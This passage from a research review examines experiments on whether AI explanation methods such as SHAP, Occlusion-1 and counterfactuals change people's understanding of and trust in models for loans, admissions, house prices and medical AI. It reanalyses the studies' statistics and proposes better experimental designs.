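| −0.10 | −0.24 |
| −0.20 | −0.09 |
| −0.26 | 0 |

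If people perceive more bias because they understand the model better, perceived bias is part of comprehension's effect, not a rival route. It becomes a rival route if a number next to "sex" reminds people that lenders have discriminated against women, and they object without noticing which direction of effect the number indicates. γ would then be negative, and the calculation would exaggerate how much comprehension lowers trust. Figures with two decimal places might instead look scientific and raise trust, making γ positive. Like a negative γ, the unusually trusting comparison group makes the calculation exaggerate how much comprehension lowers trust.

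The redesign experiment gives a reason to doubt that γ is zero. If displays affected trust only through comprehension, the same calculation for the redesign would give 0.20 / −0.07, or about −2.9. Raising comprehension by one standard deviation would then lower trust by nearly three, which is hard to believe. Either the redesign affected trust by another route or its apparent effect was partly chance. The redesign differed from the printed numbers, but both changed what people saw as well as what they understood.

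The 0.68 may also overstate the gain in understanding, because most of the comprehension score depends on knowing the direction of each feature's influence, which a plus or minus sign shows. If half of the gain came from reading the signs without understanding the model any better, the numbers raised real understanding by only 0.34 standard deviations. The effect per standard deviation of real understanding would then be −0.26 / 0.34, or −0.76.

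### The p-values look too small

Kaufman and colleagues report that nearly all of these differences are highly significant. With 75 people per group, most of them should not be. For two groups of n people, a standardised difference d gives a test statistic of

t = d × √(n/2)

For the effect of the printed numbers on perceived bias, t is 0.22 × √37.5, or 1.35. If the numbers had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about 18% of the time, but the paper reports this probability as less than 0.1%. The last column below is recalculated from the reported effect sizes and does not appear in the paper.

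| Experiment | Measure | d | Reported p | p with 75 people per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed numbers | Comprehension | 0.68 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Printed numbers | Perceived bias | 0.22 | < 0.001 | 0.18 |
| Printed numbers | Trust | −0.26 | < 0.001 | 0.11 |
| Fairer model | Comprehension | −0.16 | 0.003 | 0.33 |
| Fairer model | Perceived bias | −0.33 | < 0.001 | 0.045 |
| Fairer model | Trust | 0.44 | < 0.001 | 0.008 |
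| Redesigned display | Comprehension | −0.07 | < 0.01 | 0.67 |
| Redesigned display | Perceived bias | −0.27 | < 0.001 | 0.10 |
| Redesigned display | Trust | 0.20 | < 0.001 | 0.22 |

The reported totals are a little inconsistent, since five new surveys of 75 people cannot produce 380 valid participants, but slightly larger groups would not explain how a d between 0.20 and 0.27 gave p = 0.001. The choice of test might explain part of the mismatch. Kaufman and colleagues used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares the order of the scores and can be more sensitive than a t-test when scores are skewed. But to produce that p-value, the test would have to be as sensitive as a t-test with roughly four to eight times as many people.

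Counting each participant's seven scenarios as separate observations would give each group 525 observations instead of 75. For perceived bias in the printed-numbers experiment, t would then be 3.56 and p about 0.0004. This method gives p-values close to all the reported ones except the one for comprehension in the redesign experiment, where it gives 0.26. The paper defines its comprehension and trust scores as sums over the seven scenarios but does not state whether the tests in these experiments compared those sums or the separate answers. Its analysis of expected loans does use trust scores for single scenarios.

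Counting the answers separately is a mistake because the Wilcoxon test assumes independent observations, and the 525 answers came from 75 people who were each asked about the same model seven times. One trust question was whether computer models can be trusted to make human decisions, and few people would change their mind about that from one applicant to the next.

The size of the error depends on how similar each person's answers are. If any two answers from the same person have a correlation of ρ, and each person gives seven answers, the variance of a group's average is 1 + 6ρ times as large as the test assumes. With ρ = 0.5, the variance is four times as large, so the t of 3.56 should be halved to 1.78, which gives a p-value of about 0.08. With ρ = 1, the extra answers add no information and t is again 1.35. Perceived bias in the printed-numbers experiment would be significant at the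 usual 5% level only if ρ were below about 0.37, which seems low for repeated questions about one model.

This affects how sure we can be of the estimated effects, but not the estimates themselves. The printed numbers clearly improved comprehension, and people very probably trusted the fairer model more. The effect of the numbers on trust and both main effects of the redesign are in the predicted direction but could be due to chance.

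The trust and perceived bias results from any one experiment amount to little more than one piece of evidence. They moved in opposite directions every time, but the two scores had a correlation of about −0.8 in the original study, so a group that happened to contain more suspicious people would score higher on perceived bias and lower on trust. Kaufman and colleagues had planned their samples using pilot data on single survey questions, which suggested that 35 to 68 people per display would be enough. Groups of 75 have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.46. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.20, they would need nearly 400 people each.

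### The comparison nobody made

The experiments cover three of the four combinations needed to test whether understanding helps people tell good models from bad ones.

| | Display that is hard to understand | Display that is easy to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Biased model | Ceteris-Paribus profiles | Ceteris-Paribus profiles with numbers; the combined display |
| Fair model | Not tested | The combined display |

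Kaufman and colleagues conclude that high comprehension of a fair model leads to less perceived bias and more trust. However, both groups in that experiment had high comprehension and the model differed between them, so the experiment shows an effect of fairness. The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that they did not vary how comprehensible the model was.

Better comprehension of the fair model might raise trust, as the calibration view predicts. It might have no effect, if people assume a model is fair and react only to signs that it isn't. It could also lower trust, if a clearer display drew more attention to sex and age, inputs that some participants objected to including at all. The existing data are consistent with all three possibilities.

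A two-by-two experiment would separate them. Researchers would randomly assign each participant to the biased or the fair model, and to Ceteris-Paribus profiles with or without numbers. They would then compare the effect of the numbers on trust in the two models:

interaction = (trust with numbers − trust without, fair model) − (trust with numbers − trust without, biased model)

If the numbers lower trust in the biased model by 0.26 and raise trust in the fair one by 0.26, the interaction is 0.52. An experiment would need about 116 people in each of the four groups for an 80% chance of detecting it. Showing that trust in the fair model rises would take about 232 people in each of the two fair-model groups. If the numbers lower trust in the biased model but don't affect trust in the fair one, the interaction is 0.26, and detecting it would take about 464 people per group.

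The two models should be of the same type and similarly accurate, and the researchers should choose applicants so that both models approve the same number. Otherwise, participants might trust the fair model more because it seems more likely to approve them for a loan.

### Changing the mediator as well

A two-by-two experiment would show how a clearer display affects trust in each model, but researchers would still only measure comprehension. One experiment could test whether displays change comprehension, and another whether comprehension changes trust. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, call this the causal-chain approach and warn that it generally fails when effects differ between people. Kaufman and colleagues' experiments also have this weakness, because they tested each link on different people.

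One alternative is the parallel design, which randomly splits participants between two experiments. In one, researchers assign only the display and measure its total effect on trust. In the other, they assign both the display and the level of comprehension, perhaps by giving some people a full lesson about the model and others only part of it. The display's direct effect is its effect among people assigned the same level of comprehension. Subtracting this from the total gives the indirect effect, which is the part due to changes in comprehension. If printed numbers lowered trust by five points overall, but by one point among people taught to the same level, the indirect effect would be −4 points.

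This works only under two assumptions. First, knowledge from the lesson must affect trust in the same way as knowledge people would have gained by themselves, which could fail if the teacher sounds critical of the bank. Second, a given gain in comprehension must change each person's trust by the same amount with either display. It isn't enough for this to be true on average. Imai and colleagues describe an invented population where it is true only on average, and the method estimates an indirect effect of 0 when the true effect is 1.

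Comprehension is hard to set to an exact level, so an encouragement design may be more practical. Researchers would randomly encourage some people to learn more, for instance by offering a bonus for each correct answer on the comprehension test. This encouragement is also an instrument, but it leaves the display unchanged, so it avoids the problem of numbers that look scientific or draw attention to sex. The bonus may affect trust only through comprehension, and it must not make anyone understand less, as it might if some people panic when money is at stake. The results would apply only to people whose comprehension responds to the encouragement.

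Researchers could increase perceived bias by telling people that the model is biased. In the earlier study of investment models, according to Kaufman's summary, an explicit statement of bias had more impact than showing the model's past biased performance. But telling people that a loan model approves 24% of men and 1.4% of women also teaches them how it behaves. To change perceived bias without changing comprehension, researchers could give everyone these figures and vary only whether an independent auditor calls the gap discriminatory. Even then, the auditor's verdict might lower trust for another reason, such as by making people think the lender is in legal trouble.

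Imai and colleagues used a simulation based on the experiment with the negative news story about an immigrant. They compared what can be learned from each design without assuming that comprehension works the same way with either display. In the simulated population, the story's effect on anxiety raised the probability of opposing immigration by 0.301.

| Design | Range of indirect effects compatible with the data |
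|---|---|
| Assign only the news story | −0.175 to 0.825 |
| Parallel design | 0.090 to 0.693 |
| Parallel encouragement design | 0.026 to 0.718 |

When only the story was assigned, even unlimited data could not show whether its effect through anxiety raised or lowered opposition. The other two designs could show the direction, but they left the size of the effect very uncertain. Even these designs could not show the direction when Imai and colleagues calculated the indirect effect with the story held at its neutral version, where the true value was close to zero and all the ranges included zero.

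They also describe a crossover design, in which each participant sees one display and then the other while the researchers hold the mediator at its earlier level. For comprehension, this is feasible in only one direction, because researchers can't easily stop people from learning when they move from plain plots to plots with numbers. People who start with the numbers will remember some of what they learned when they move to the plain plots. Their trust at that point, minus the trust of people who saw the plain plots first, would estimate the effect of the extra knowledge with the display held constant.

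The comparison would fail if people also carried over their first impression of the model or repeated their earlier trust rating. A delay would help with both problems. Imai and colleagues cite an immigration survey that left two weeks between rounds and found little carry-over. In a study of comprehension, though, participants might forget what they had learned about the model, so researchers would have to test their understanding again before asking whether they trust it.

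## Experiments in which understanding and trust move separately

Several research teams have assigned explanations at random and measured both understanding and trust. In some experiments, the explanation changed one but not the other. These results limit how strongly understanding can affect trust. If learning how a model behaves always raised trust, an interface that taught people a lot should raise trust too, unless something else about it lowered trust by the same amount. However, an average can stay the same while some people's scores rise and others' fall, and a small experiment can miss a real effect.

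### Learning how an admissions algorithm works

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, tested whether people with little knowledge of algorithms could learn how a model rates graduate school applicants. The model added up 15 weighted attributes, such as grades and test scores, to rate each applicant from "strong reject" to "strong accept".

The study randomly assigned its 199 participants to five groups of about 40. A control group saw only a list of the attributes, and the other four groups each used a different interface. "White-box" interfaces had a bar chart of how the weighted attributes added up, while "black-box" ones showed only an applicant's attributes and the verdict. Each kind had an interactive version, in which users could change the attributes and see how the verdict changed, and a static version with a fixed set of applicants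 to browse.

Participants then answered 12 test questions in which they predicted verdicts, picked the change that would most help an applicant, and judged the effect of attributes whose names the researchers had hidden. Hiding the names stopped people from relying on general knowledge, such as the assumption that better grades help. The table shows how much higher each group scored than the control group, with confidence intervals calculated from the reported standard errors.

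| Interface | Test score (out of 12) | Felt understanding (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7), with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, interactive | +2.87 | +0.69 | +0.05 (−0.46 to 0.56) |
| Black-box, interactive | +2.31 | +0.64 | +0.24 (−0.29 to 0.77) |
| White-box, static | +1.34 | +0.30 | +0.24 (−0.29 to 0.77) |
| Black-box, static | +0.55 | +0.28 | +0.02 (−0.51 to 0.55) |

The control group got 4.6 questions right on average. The white-box interactive interface raised this to 7.5, an improvement of about 1.5 standard deviations, though people took more than twice as long. Trust hardly changed. (The text of the paper describes all four gains in test scores as significant, but its own figures do not support this for the black-box static interface.)

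Participants' comments suggest one reason is that knowing how much each attribute counts does not address some objections to algorithmic decisions. Some participants thought the algorithm was reliable but disliked the idea of a machine making the final decision. Others wanted to make their case to a person, or expected an algorithm to overlook exceptional circumstances.

The hidden attributes may also have kept trust down. One participant complained that "the mystery variables have a lot of weight". Cheng and colleagues argue that the hidden attributes did not affect their main results, because every group saw them. But participants could object to the attributes' weight only if they had learned how much they counted, so the interfaces that taught people the most may have gained less trust than they otherwise would have.

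The study also shows how felt understanding and trust can correlate without either affecting the other. Each extra point of self-reported technical literacy was associated with 0.59 more points of felt understanding and 0.56 more points of trust, but with test scores 0.31 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People comfortable with technology may both feel that they understand a model and trust it, so technical literacy is a likely confounder in surveys that use only self-ratings.

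### Opposite reactions to the same facts

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping Designers in the Loop*, looked at models that predict whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Developers of such models face trade-offs. In one example, reducing the gap in errors between Black and White defendants from 158 to 21 raised total errors from 1,253 to 1,651.

Of the 286 participants in the analysis, 179 used an interface that let them choose between models and see what mistakes each would make. Some saw the mistakes as coloured dots and others read about them in text. The remaining 107 answered the questions without using an interface. They got 37% of the test questions about trade-offs right, compared with 56% for those who saw the dots and 66% for those who read the text. Interface users rated their own understanding only about 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those without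 an interface, a difference that could be due to chance.

Participants rated their trust in the algorithm's predictions before and after using the interface. Afterwards, 22.3% (about 40 people) trusted the predictions more and 25.1% (about 45) trusted them less, so an average could have shown almost no change. In the group without an interface, 30% changed their ratings after only answering the questions, so some of the changes were probably noise or a reaction to the questions. Still, significantly more people changed their ratings after using an interface.

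Some of the disagreement came from what people had expected. One participant thought an accuracy of around 70% was fairly good, while another trusted the algorithm less because of its "large error rate". A third noticed that developers could adjust the settings to get almost any result they wanted. If the same fact reassures people who expected worse and disappoints people who expected better, teaching people about a model can change individuals' trust a great deal without changing the average.

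Yu and colleagues tested whether people understood the choice between possible models, not how one model reaches its decisions. Their results may therefore be better evidence about trust in prediction algorithms generally than about trust in a particular tool.

### Simple models that people can predict

A much larger set of experiments measured whether people followed a model whose output they could predict. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had 3,800 people estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Everyone given a model saw the same predictions, but the model used either two inputs (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Half of the participants could see the weight of each input, and the rest saw only the prediction.

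In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. They were best at predicting the two-input model with visible weights, but they did not follow it more closely than they followed the other models. Following it more closely would have improved their estimates, because the model was more accurate than they were. With about 250 people per group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a standardised difference of 0.25, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the result. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave similar results.

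Visible weights made people worse at catching the model's mistakes. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were far too high, but people who could see the weights were less likely to correct them. In a later experiment, the difference almost disappeared when a message pointed out that the apartments were unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartments. Participants who saw the weights of all eight inputs did worst at predicting the model and at estimating prices.

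In another experiment, people estimated each price before they saw the model, and those shown its weights corrected the mistakes better. Asking for a first answer may therefore affect reliance as much as the explanation does. Spillner and colleagues call the evidence on this unclear, citing one study in which people who answered first were less likely to agree with an AI and another in which answering first improved the joint decisions of people and AI.

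These experiments were done when researchers often tested linear models with hand-made charts. They are still useful because the researchers knew exactly how the models worked, but they provide little evidence about the explanations people now get for more complex systems. A more recent experiment with a complex model showed that people's reliance can rise while their ability to predict the model stays the same.

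### More delegation without better prediction

In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate Dutch house prices with help from a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. One group saw single-value counterfactuals, which describe changes that would alter the prediction. For example, the predicted price would be €50,000 lower if the house had 95 square metres of living space and dated from 1970. A second group saw interval counterfactuals, which give ranges instead, such as 90 to 100 square metres and 1965 to 1975. A third group saw SHAP scores, and a control group saw predictions without explanations.

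The experiment had three rounds. In the first, participants saw the AI's predictions and explanations while estimating the true prices of 20 houses. In the second, they saw only a description of each house and estimated both its true price and what the AI would predict. In the third, they decided for each of 30 houses whether to estimate the price themselves or let the AI do it. Accurate estimates improved their chance of winning a £50 gift card.

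People who had seen interval counterfactuals chose the AI significantly more often than the control group. SHAP scores and single-value counterfactuals had no significant effect. But none of the explanations made people significantly better at predicting the AI in the second round. When the researchers hid three of the ten facts about a house, all four groups chose the AI more than half the time, and no explanation made a significant difference.

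The abstract nevertheless reports that intervals improved understanding. The evidence for this comes from the first round, in which the interval group estimated prices more accurately than the control group. The AI's prediction was on the screen, so people could have improved their estimates by copying it without understanding how the AI worked. In the third round, people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. The first and third rounds may therefore both have measured reliance, and only the second tested whether people could predict the AI.

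Röber and colleagues also found that women made smaller errors than men and delegated more. They suggest that women trusted the AI more because they understood it better, but copying the AI's predictions would produce the same pattern.

The intervals may have taught people something that the second round did not detect. Participants saw the AI's actual prediction after every house, so even the control group could learn from feedback. With about 59 people per group, the experiment could also have missed a difference smaller than half a standard deviation.

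The paper's abstract calls the design "within-subjects", which would mean that everyone saw every type of explanation, but according to the methods section, each person was assigned to only one. The comparisons are therefore between different people, which makes the group sizes more important. The abstract also claims that intervals were clearly superior to the other explanations, although the differences between explanation types were not significant.

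The effect on delegation is also implausibly large if every choice was a separate decision. The reported coefficient of 3.989 multiplies the odds of choosing the AI by about 54, so someone who would otherwise choose it half the time would choose it 98% of the time. Many participants probably either chose the AI almost every time or chose themselves almost every time. If so, the result depends on the habits of a few dozen people in each group rather than on hundreds of independent choices.

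### Feeling informed about medical AI

In other experiments, trust differed along with how well people felt they understood, while test scores barely differed. Gong, Tang and Peng (2024), in *The effect of subjective understanding on patients’ trust in AI*, studied robots that mix drugs for hospital infusions. In one experiment, 130 people imagined needing an infusion. A random half read that a pharmacist would prepare it, and the rest read that an AI robot would.

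| Measure | Pharmacist | Robot | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.75 | 4.78 | 0.81 |
| Felt understanding (1 to 7) | 5.24 | 4.41 | 0.72 |
| Test score (out of 3) | 1.14 | 0.95 | 0.26 (not significant) |

Gong and colleagues conclude that people trust pharmacists more because they feel they understand them better, even though they know no more about them. However, their knowledge test had three questions with three options each, so guessing would give an average score of 1. The questions covered details such as the angle of the syringe and how often someone checks the prescription, which few people outside a hospital pharmacy would know. Both groups were essentially guessing, so the test cannot show whether knowledge affects trust.

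Replacing a pharmacist with a robot also changes much more than people's sense of understanding. The trust questionnaire asked whether the pharmacist or robot would put the patient's medical needs first and would admit to a mistake. People might doubt that a robot would do either, even if they felt they understood it well.

In another experiment, Gong and colleagues tried to raise felt understanding directly by having half of the 200 participants read a consent form that explained how the hospital would prepare the infusion. With the form, felt understanding of the robot rose from 3.72 to 5.19. Felt understanding of the pharmacist rose from 5.06 to 5.56, which was not a significant increase.

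The paper concludes that the form increased trust in the robot, but does not report average trust with and without the form. The conclusion comes from a mediation analysis, which is valid only if nothing else makes felt understanding and trust rise together. The reported estimates imply that each extra point of felt understanding went with about 0.55 points of trust. If that link is causal, the form should have raised trust by about 0.8 points (1.47 × 0.55). Comparing the two groups' average trust would have tested this.

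Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, compared people with and without an explanation. People overestimated how well they understood doctors' decisions, which made algorithms seem harder to understand by comparison. In two experiments on detecting skin cancer, a brief picture of how the diagnosis worked raised people's ratings of how well they understood the algorithm by 1.4 to 1.5 points on a seven-point scale. Their willingness to use the algorithm rose by 0.7 to 0.8 points.

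The same team tested the idea outside the laboratory with Google adverts for a skin cancer app, which appeared about 14,000 times. About 3.3% of views led to a click when the advert said only that the app checked for cancerous moles, and 6.4% did when it added that the algorithm compared the shape, size and colour of moles with those of cancerous ones.

These results show that short explanations can make people more willing to use medical AI. They are weaker evidence that the *feeling* of understanding is responsible, because the explanations also contained information. Someone who learns that an algorithm compares moles with known cancers may reasonably think it more useful. The studies also measured clicks and stated willingness to use an app, which are closer to reliance than to trust.

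An explanation without content would more cleanly separate the feeling of understanding from the information. Gong and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak, which found that people can feel they understand an algorithm just because they expect an explanation. Gong and colleagues suggest that hospitals could take advantage of this by promising explanations that few patients ever read.

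Some recent evidence suggests that explanations can persuade people too much. DHInsights (2026) reports on a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August, in which family doctors and laypeople used AI to help diagnose skin lesions from images. Adding explanations to the AI's recommendations seemed to do more harm than good in some situations, possibly because people found the mere presence of an explanation convincing.

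### SHAP and forged signatures

Hamm, Klesel and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation matters*, tested whether SHAP makes people trust an AI that detects forged signatures. Participants compared 20 pairs of signatures and saw the AI's verdict on each pair, 16 of which were correct. The treatment group could also use a slider to colour the pixels that SHAP had identified as signs of forgery (red) or authenticity (green).

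Average trust was almost the same with and without SHAP (p = 0.77). But across both groups, people who thought the AI had made its reasoning clear trusted it more, and this link was unlikely to be due to chance. At first sight, the trial seems to show that people's sense of understanding the AI matters to their trust, but that SHAP does not.

However, SHAP did not significantly change how well people felt they understood the AI. On a four-statement scale, the average was 4.24 without SHAP and 4.58 with it (p = 0.31). Hamm and colleagues then switched to the one statement on which the groups differed, which was about whether the AI had made its reasoning process clear (3.74 without SHAP and 4.65 with it, p = 0.03). They argue that the other statements were more about the dashboard as a whole. That is plausible, but choosing a statement after seeing the results makes it more likely that the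 difference was due to chance.

Even if the difference of 0.91 points was real, the trial was too small to show whether it affected trust. Based on the reported figures, each extra point on this statement was associated with about 0.23 more points of trust. If that link is entirely causal, SHAP should have raised trust by about 0.2 points. With 79 people, the trial had only about a one-in-eight chance of detecting an effect that small.

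The researchers excluded 27 of the 67 people in the treatment group because they had used the slider five times or fewer. The control group had no slider, so similarly uninterested people stayed in it, which undid part of the random assignment. The exclusions probably favored SHAP, since the people who remained had chosen to explore the explanations, but trust still did not rise.

### Does trust follow the feeling of understanding?

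These results could mean that trust depends on how well people feel they understand a model, and hardly at all on what they know about it. The experiments on medical AI fit this idea, and so do the ratings that Truss and colleagues collected in 2026 for charts with written explanations. The admissions experiment fits it less well, because its two interactive interfaces raised felt understanding by 0.69 and 0.64 points but trust by only 0.05 and 0.24.

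Those small gains in trust are at most weak evidence against the idea that felt understanding raises trust. If each point of felt understanding added 0.55 points of trust, as the consent-form experiment suggests, the interactive interfaces should have raised trust by 0.38 and 0.35 points, both well within the confidence intervals. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.38, Cheng and colleagues would have needed about 145 people per group instead of 40. Their experiment and the SHAP trial are too small to show whether felt understanding affects trust.

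A more direct test would change how well people feel they understand something without giving them new information. It could use the method of Gong and colleagues, who asked 130 people to describe in detail how a pharmacist or a robot prepares an infusion. Writing the description lowered felt understanding of the pharmacist from 5.65 to 4.51, as the illusion of explanatory depth would predict. Felt understanding of the robot started low and stayed at 3.3.

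They did not ask these participants about trust. If trust falls by 0.55 points for each point that felt understanding falls, writing the description should have lowered trust in the pharmacist by about 0.6 points. An experiment with fewer than 30 people per group would probably detect a drop of that size, because ratings of pharmacists vary little. A similar test for AI would need around 200 people per group. When Chromik and colleagues asked people in their moderated study to explain a model they had explored with SHAP, felt understanding fell by 0.65 points, so the expected fall in trust would be only about 0.36 points. Even with that many people, trust might fall because writing made participants notice a flaw in the model, so researchers would have to check what participants wrote.

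Weak explanations and small samples are less convincing reasons why *tested* understanding did not change trust. Cheng and colleagues' best interface raised test scores by about 1.5 standard deviations, more than twice the gain from printing numbers on the loan display. In the loan experiments, each standard deviation of extra comprehension appeared to lower trust by 0.38 standard deviations. At that rate, Cheng and colleagues' interface should have lowered trust in the admissions algorithm by about 0.66 points, which is outside the interval for the change in trust (−0.46 to 0.56). The apartment experiments were large enough to detect much smaller effects, but people still followed the model they could predict best no more closely than the others.

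These results are compatible with the loan study because participants learned different things. In the loan study, they could see a model lend to a man and refuse a woman with the same qualifications. Cheng and colleagues' participants mostly learned how much weight an algorithm gave to grades and test scores, and they had little to object to apart from the hidden attributes. Yu and colleagues' participants did learn something troubling, that making the predictions fairer would mean more mistakes. Almost as many of them gained trust in the predictions as lost it.

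## Do the findings hold for other explanation tools?

In the loan study, people who better understood the model trusted it less, apparently because they noticed its bias. Another explanation tool might not produce the same result if it makes the bias harder to see. How visible the bias is depends on how the tool displays its explanation and on what it calculates, since two tools can give very different numbers for the same decision.

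### Different numbers for the same decision

SHAP and a simpler method called Occlusion-1 show how large the difference can be. Let F be the set of all the model's features. Let f(S) be the model's output when the features in a set S have the applicant's own values and the rest have baseline values, such as those of a typical applicant. Lundberg and Lee give the SHAP contribution of feature i as

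SHAP(i) = Σ [|S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

The sum covers every set S that leaves out feature i, |S| is the number of features in S, and n! means 1 × 2 × … × n, with 0! equal to 1. In effect, SHAP switches the features from their baseline values to the applicant's values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that feature i makes. (Lundberg and Lee use the model's expected output for the missing features instead of fixed baseline values. Later in their paper they also print a version of the formula that breaks down when every feature is present, because it requires the factorial of −1.)

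Occlusion-1 makes only one comparison. It returns feature i to its baseline value, leaves everything else alone, and records how much the output changes:

Occlusion-1(i) = f(F) − f(F without i)

Suppose a model predicts a person's risk from two risk factors, A and B. It predicts 0.1 for someone with neither, 0.3 with only A, 0.2 with only B, and 0.8 with both. The table explains the prediction of 0.8.

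| | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding A first | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Adding B first | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| SHAP (average of the two orders) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Occlusion-1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The SHAP contributions add up to 0.7, the difference between this person's risk and the baseline. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. The Occlusion-1 contributions add up to more than the whole prediction, because A and B together add 0.4 beyond their separate effects and Occlusion-1 counts that 0.4 twice, once for each. LIME's contributions can differ from both. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's usual settings do not reproduce the SHAP values, so its contributions may not add up to the model's output.

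In this example, both methods rank A above B, so a reader might draw the same conclusion from either. Now suppose a loan model gives a risk score of 0.1 to a man in a well-paid occupation, 0.7 to a woman in the same occupation, 0.7 to a man in a badly paid one, and 0.8 to a woman in a badly paid one. For the last applicant, SHAP gives sex and occupation 0.35 each. Occlusion-1 gives them only 0.1 each, because changing either one alone lowers her score by only 0.1. Someone who reads the Occlusion-1 display correctly could conclude that sex barely affects the model's scores, and keep trusting the model.

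The loan study could not detect such effects, because all six displays showed the same contributions. Its LIME display used LIME's layout but SHAP's feature order.

### Charts and text for a cancer-risk model

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) compared SHAP and Occlusion-1 in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*. They used QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's cancer risk from symptoms and other risk factors. The baseline was a healthy 40-year-old non-smoker of the same sex as the patient.

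One fictitious patient was a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, loss of appetite and difficulty swallowing. QCancer estimated her risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer at 31.9%. According to Occlusion-1, difficulty swallowing raised her risk by 30.8 percentage points, age by 28.7, indigestion by 22.1, smoking by 17.7 and loss of appetite by 11.3, while her weight lowered it by 2.2. Each figure is correct for a change in that factor alone, but they add up to about 108 points, more than three times her predicted risk.

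Rago and colleagues recruited 99 members of the public and 69 medical students. Everyone saw SHAP charts for two patients. For two other patients, half of each group saw Occlusion-1 charts and the other half saw Occlusion-1 text, such as "heavy smoking increased this risk by 17.675%". After each explanation, participants rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood it and how much they trusted it. The table shows how much higher they rated the Occlusion-1 charts and text than the SHAP charts, with 95% confidence intervals.

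| Group | Explanation | Felt understanding | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Occlusion-1 chart | +0.10 (−0.30 to 0.49) | +0.33 (−0.07 to 0.73) |
| Public | Occlusion-1 text | +0.79 (0.41 to 1.17) | +0.44 (0.10 to 0.78) |
| Students | Occlusion-1 chart | +0.51 (−0.07 to 1.09) | +0.57 (0.04 to 1.10) |
| Students | Occlusion-1 text | +0.67 (0.18 to 1.16) | +0.23 (−0.25 to 0.71) |

Rago and colleagues conclude that format is often the critical factor, more than content. The public's ratings of their own understanding support this. They were almost the same for a SHAP chart and an Occlusion-1 chart, and higher for text than for either chart.

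The choice between chart and text cannot fully explain the trust ratings. If we combine the two groups and give more weight to the more precise estimates, people trusted Occlusion-1 charts 0.42 points more than SHAP charts (0.10 to 0.74), and they trusted Occlusion-1 text 0.37 points more than SHAP charts (0.09 to 0.65). Trust therefore rose by about the same amount whether or not the format changed.

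The formula may not explain the difference between Occlusion-1 and SHAP, because the notes telling readers what the percentages meant also differed. The Occlusion-1 note explained how the risk would change if one feature changed. The SHAP note described each percentage as "an indicative importance only", aggregated over various combinations of other values. A reader might trust an explanation less after reading such a vague description, whatever the chart showed.

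Rago and colleagues also tested comprehension by asking participants to pick the correct meaning of the percentages from four options. The reported odds imply that a typical member of the public was right 32% of the time for SHAP and 25% for Occlusion-1, while a typical student was right 24% of the time for SHAP and 39% for Occlusion-1. Guessing would give 25%, and only the students' result for Occlusion-1 was reliably better than that, so the study cannot show how tested comprehension relates to trust. It measured trust in the explanation, and someone can trust an explanation while distrusting the model it describes.

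### Why the format can matter more than the method

These test results may explain why the choice of method might have little effect on lay users. If readers do not know what a percentage means, replacing it with one that means something else can affect them only by changing what they see, such as the order of the features or the length of the bars.

Scale had a large effect on what people could read from the charts. All the charts used the same scale, so the bars for low-risk patients were short. For these patients, only 46% of the public could name the most important feature from a SHAP chart and 57% from an Occlusion-1 chart, compared with 90% from text. For high-risk patients, whose bars were longer, the figures were 81% for SHAP, 85% for Occlusion-1 and 89% for text. Stretching the axis would probably have removed most of the difference.

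However, content and format cannot be fully separated. SHAP bars were shorter than Occlusion-1 bars on the same scale because the two methods calculate different things. Rago and colleagues also left out a text version of SHAP because they thought simple sentences would misrepresent its averages over many combinations. Without that version, it is unclear whether people preferred Occlusion-1 text for its format or its content.

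In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) varied the format of an explanation but kept its content the same. They asked 213 people to adjust a simulated egg-cooking machine until it produced a soft-boiled egg. The machine had six settings, including the egg's mass, its starting temperature and the altitude. An AI system recommended values that were close but needed correcting. It used Bayesian optimisation, a method that searches for good settings by repeatedly trying some and updating its estimate of what will work. The explanation showed which settings to change, as a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text written by GPT-4.

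Participants rated their understanding of the recommendations at 3.9 out of 5 with the chart, 4.0 with the rules and 3.8 with the text. Their total trust scores were 62.8, 59.9 and 60.9. None of these differences was significant.

The paper's title claims more than this evidence supports. Chakraborty and colleagues planned their sample to detect a standardised difference of 0.2, but with 71 people per format, the difference between two formats would have to be about 0.47 to have an 80% chance of being detected. Before anyone saw an explanation, the group later shown the chart also happened to trust the system 3.8 points more than the group later shown the rules. Trust then rose by 2.6 points with the chart, 3.5 with the rules and 1.6 with the text. Comparing these gains would have been a more sensitive test than comparing the final scores.

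The second half of the title, that explanations do matter, has a different problem. Everyone cooked three eggs without an explanation and then three with one, so practice might account for some of the rise in trust. Success might too, since the share of perfect eggs rose from 29% to 54%.

Format may have mattered for QCancer but not for the egg machine because the egg explanations were easier to use. They showed people which settings to adjust, and people could tell from the next egg whether the advice had worked. Readers of the cancer charts had to interpret small bars and got no feedback. The two studies differ in many other ways, so this is only a plausible guess.

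### One tool can have very different effects

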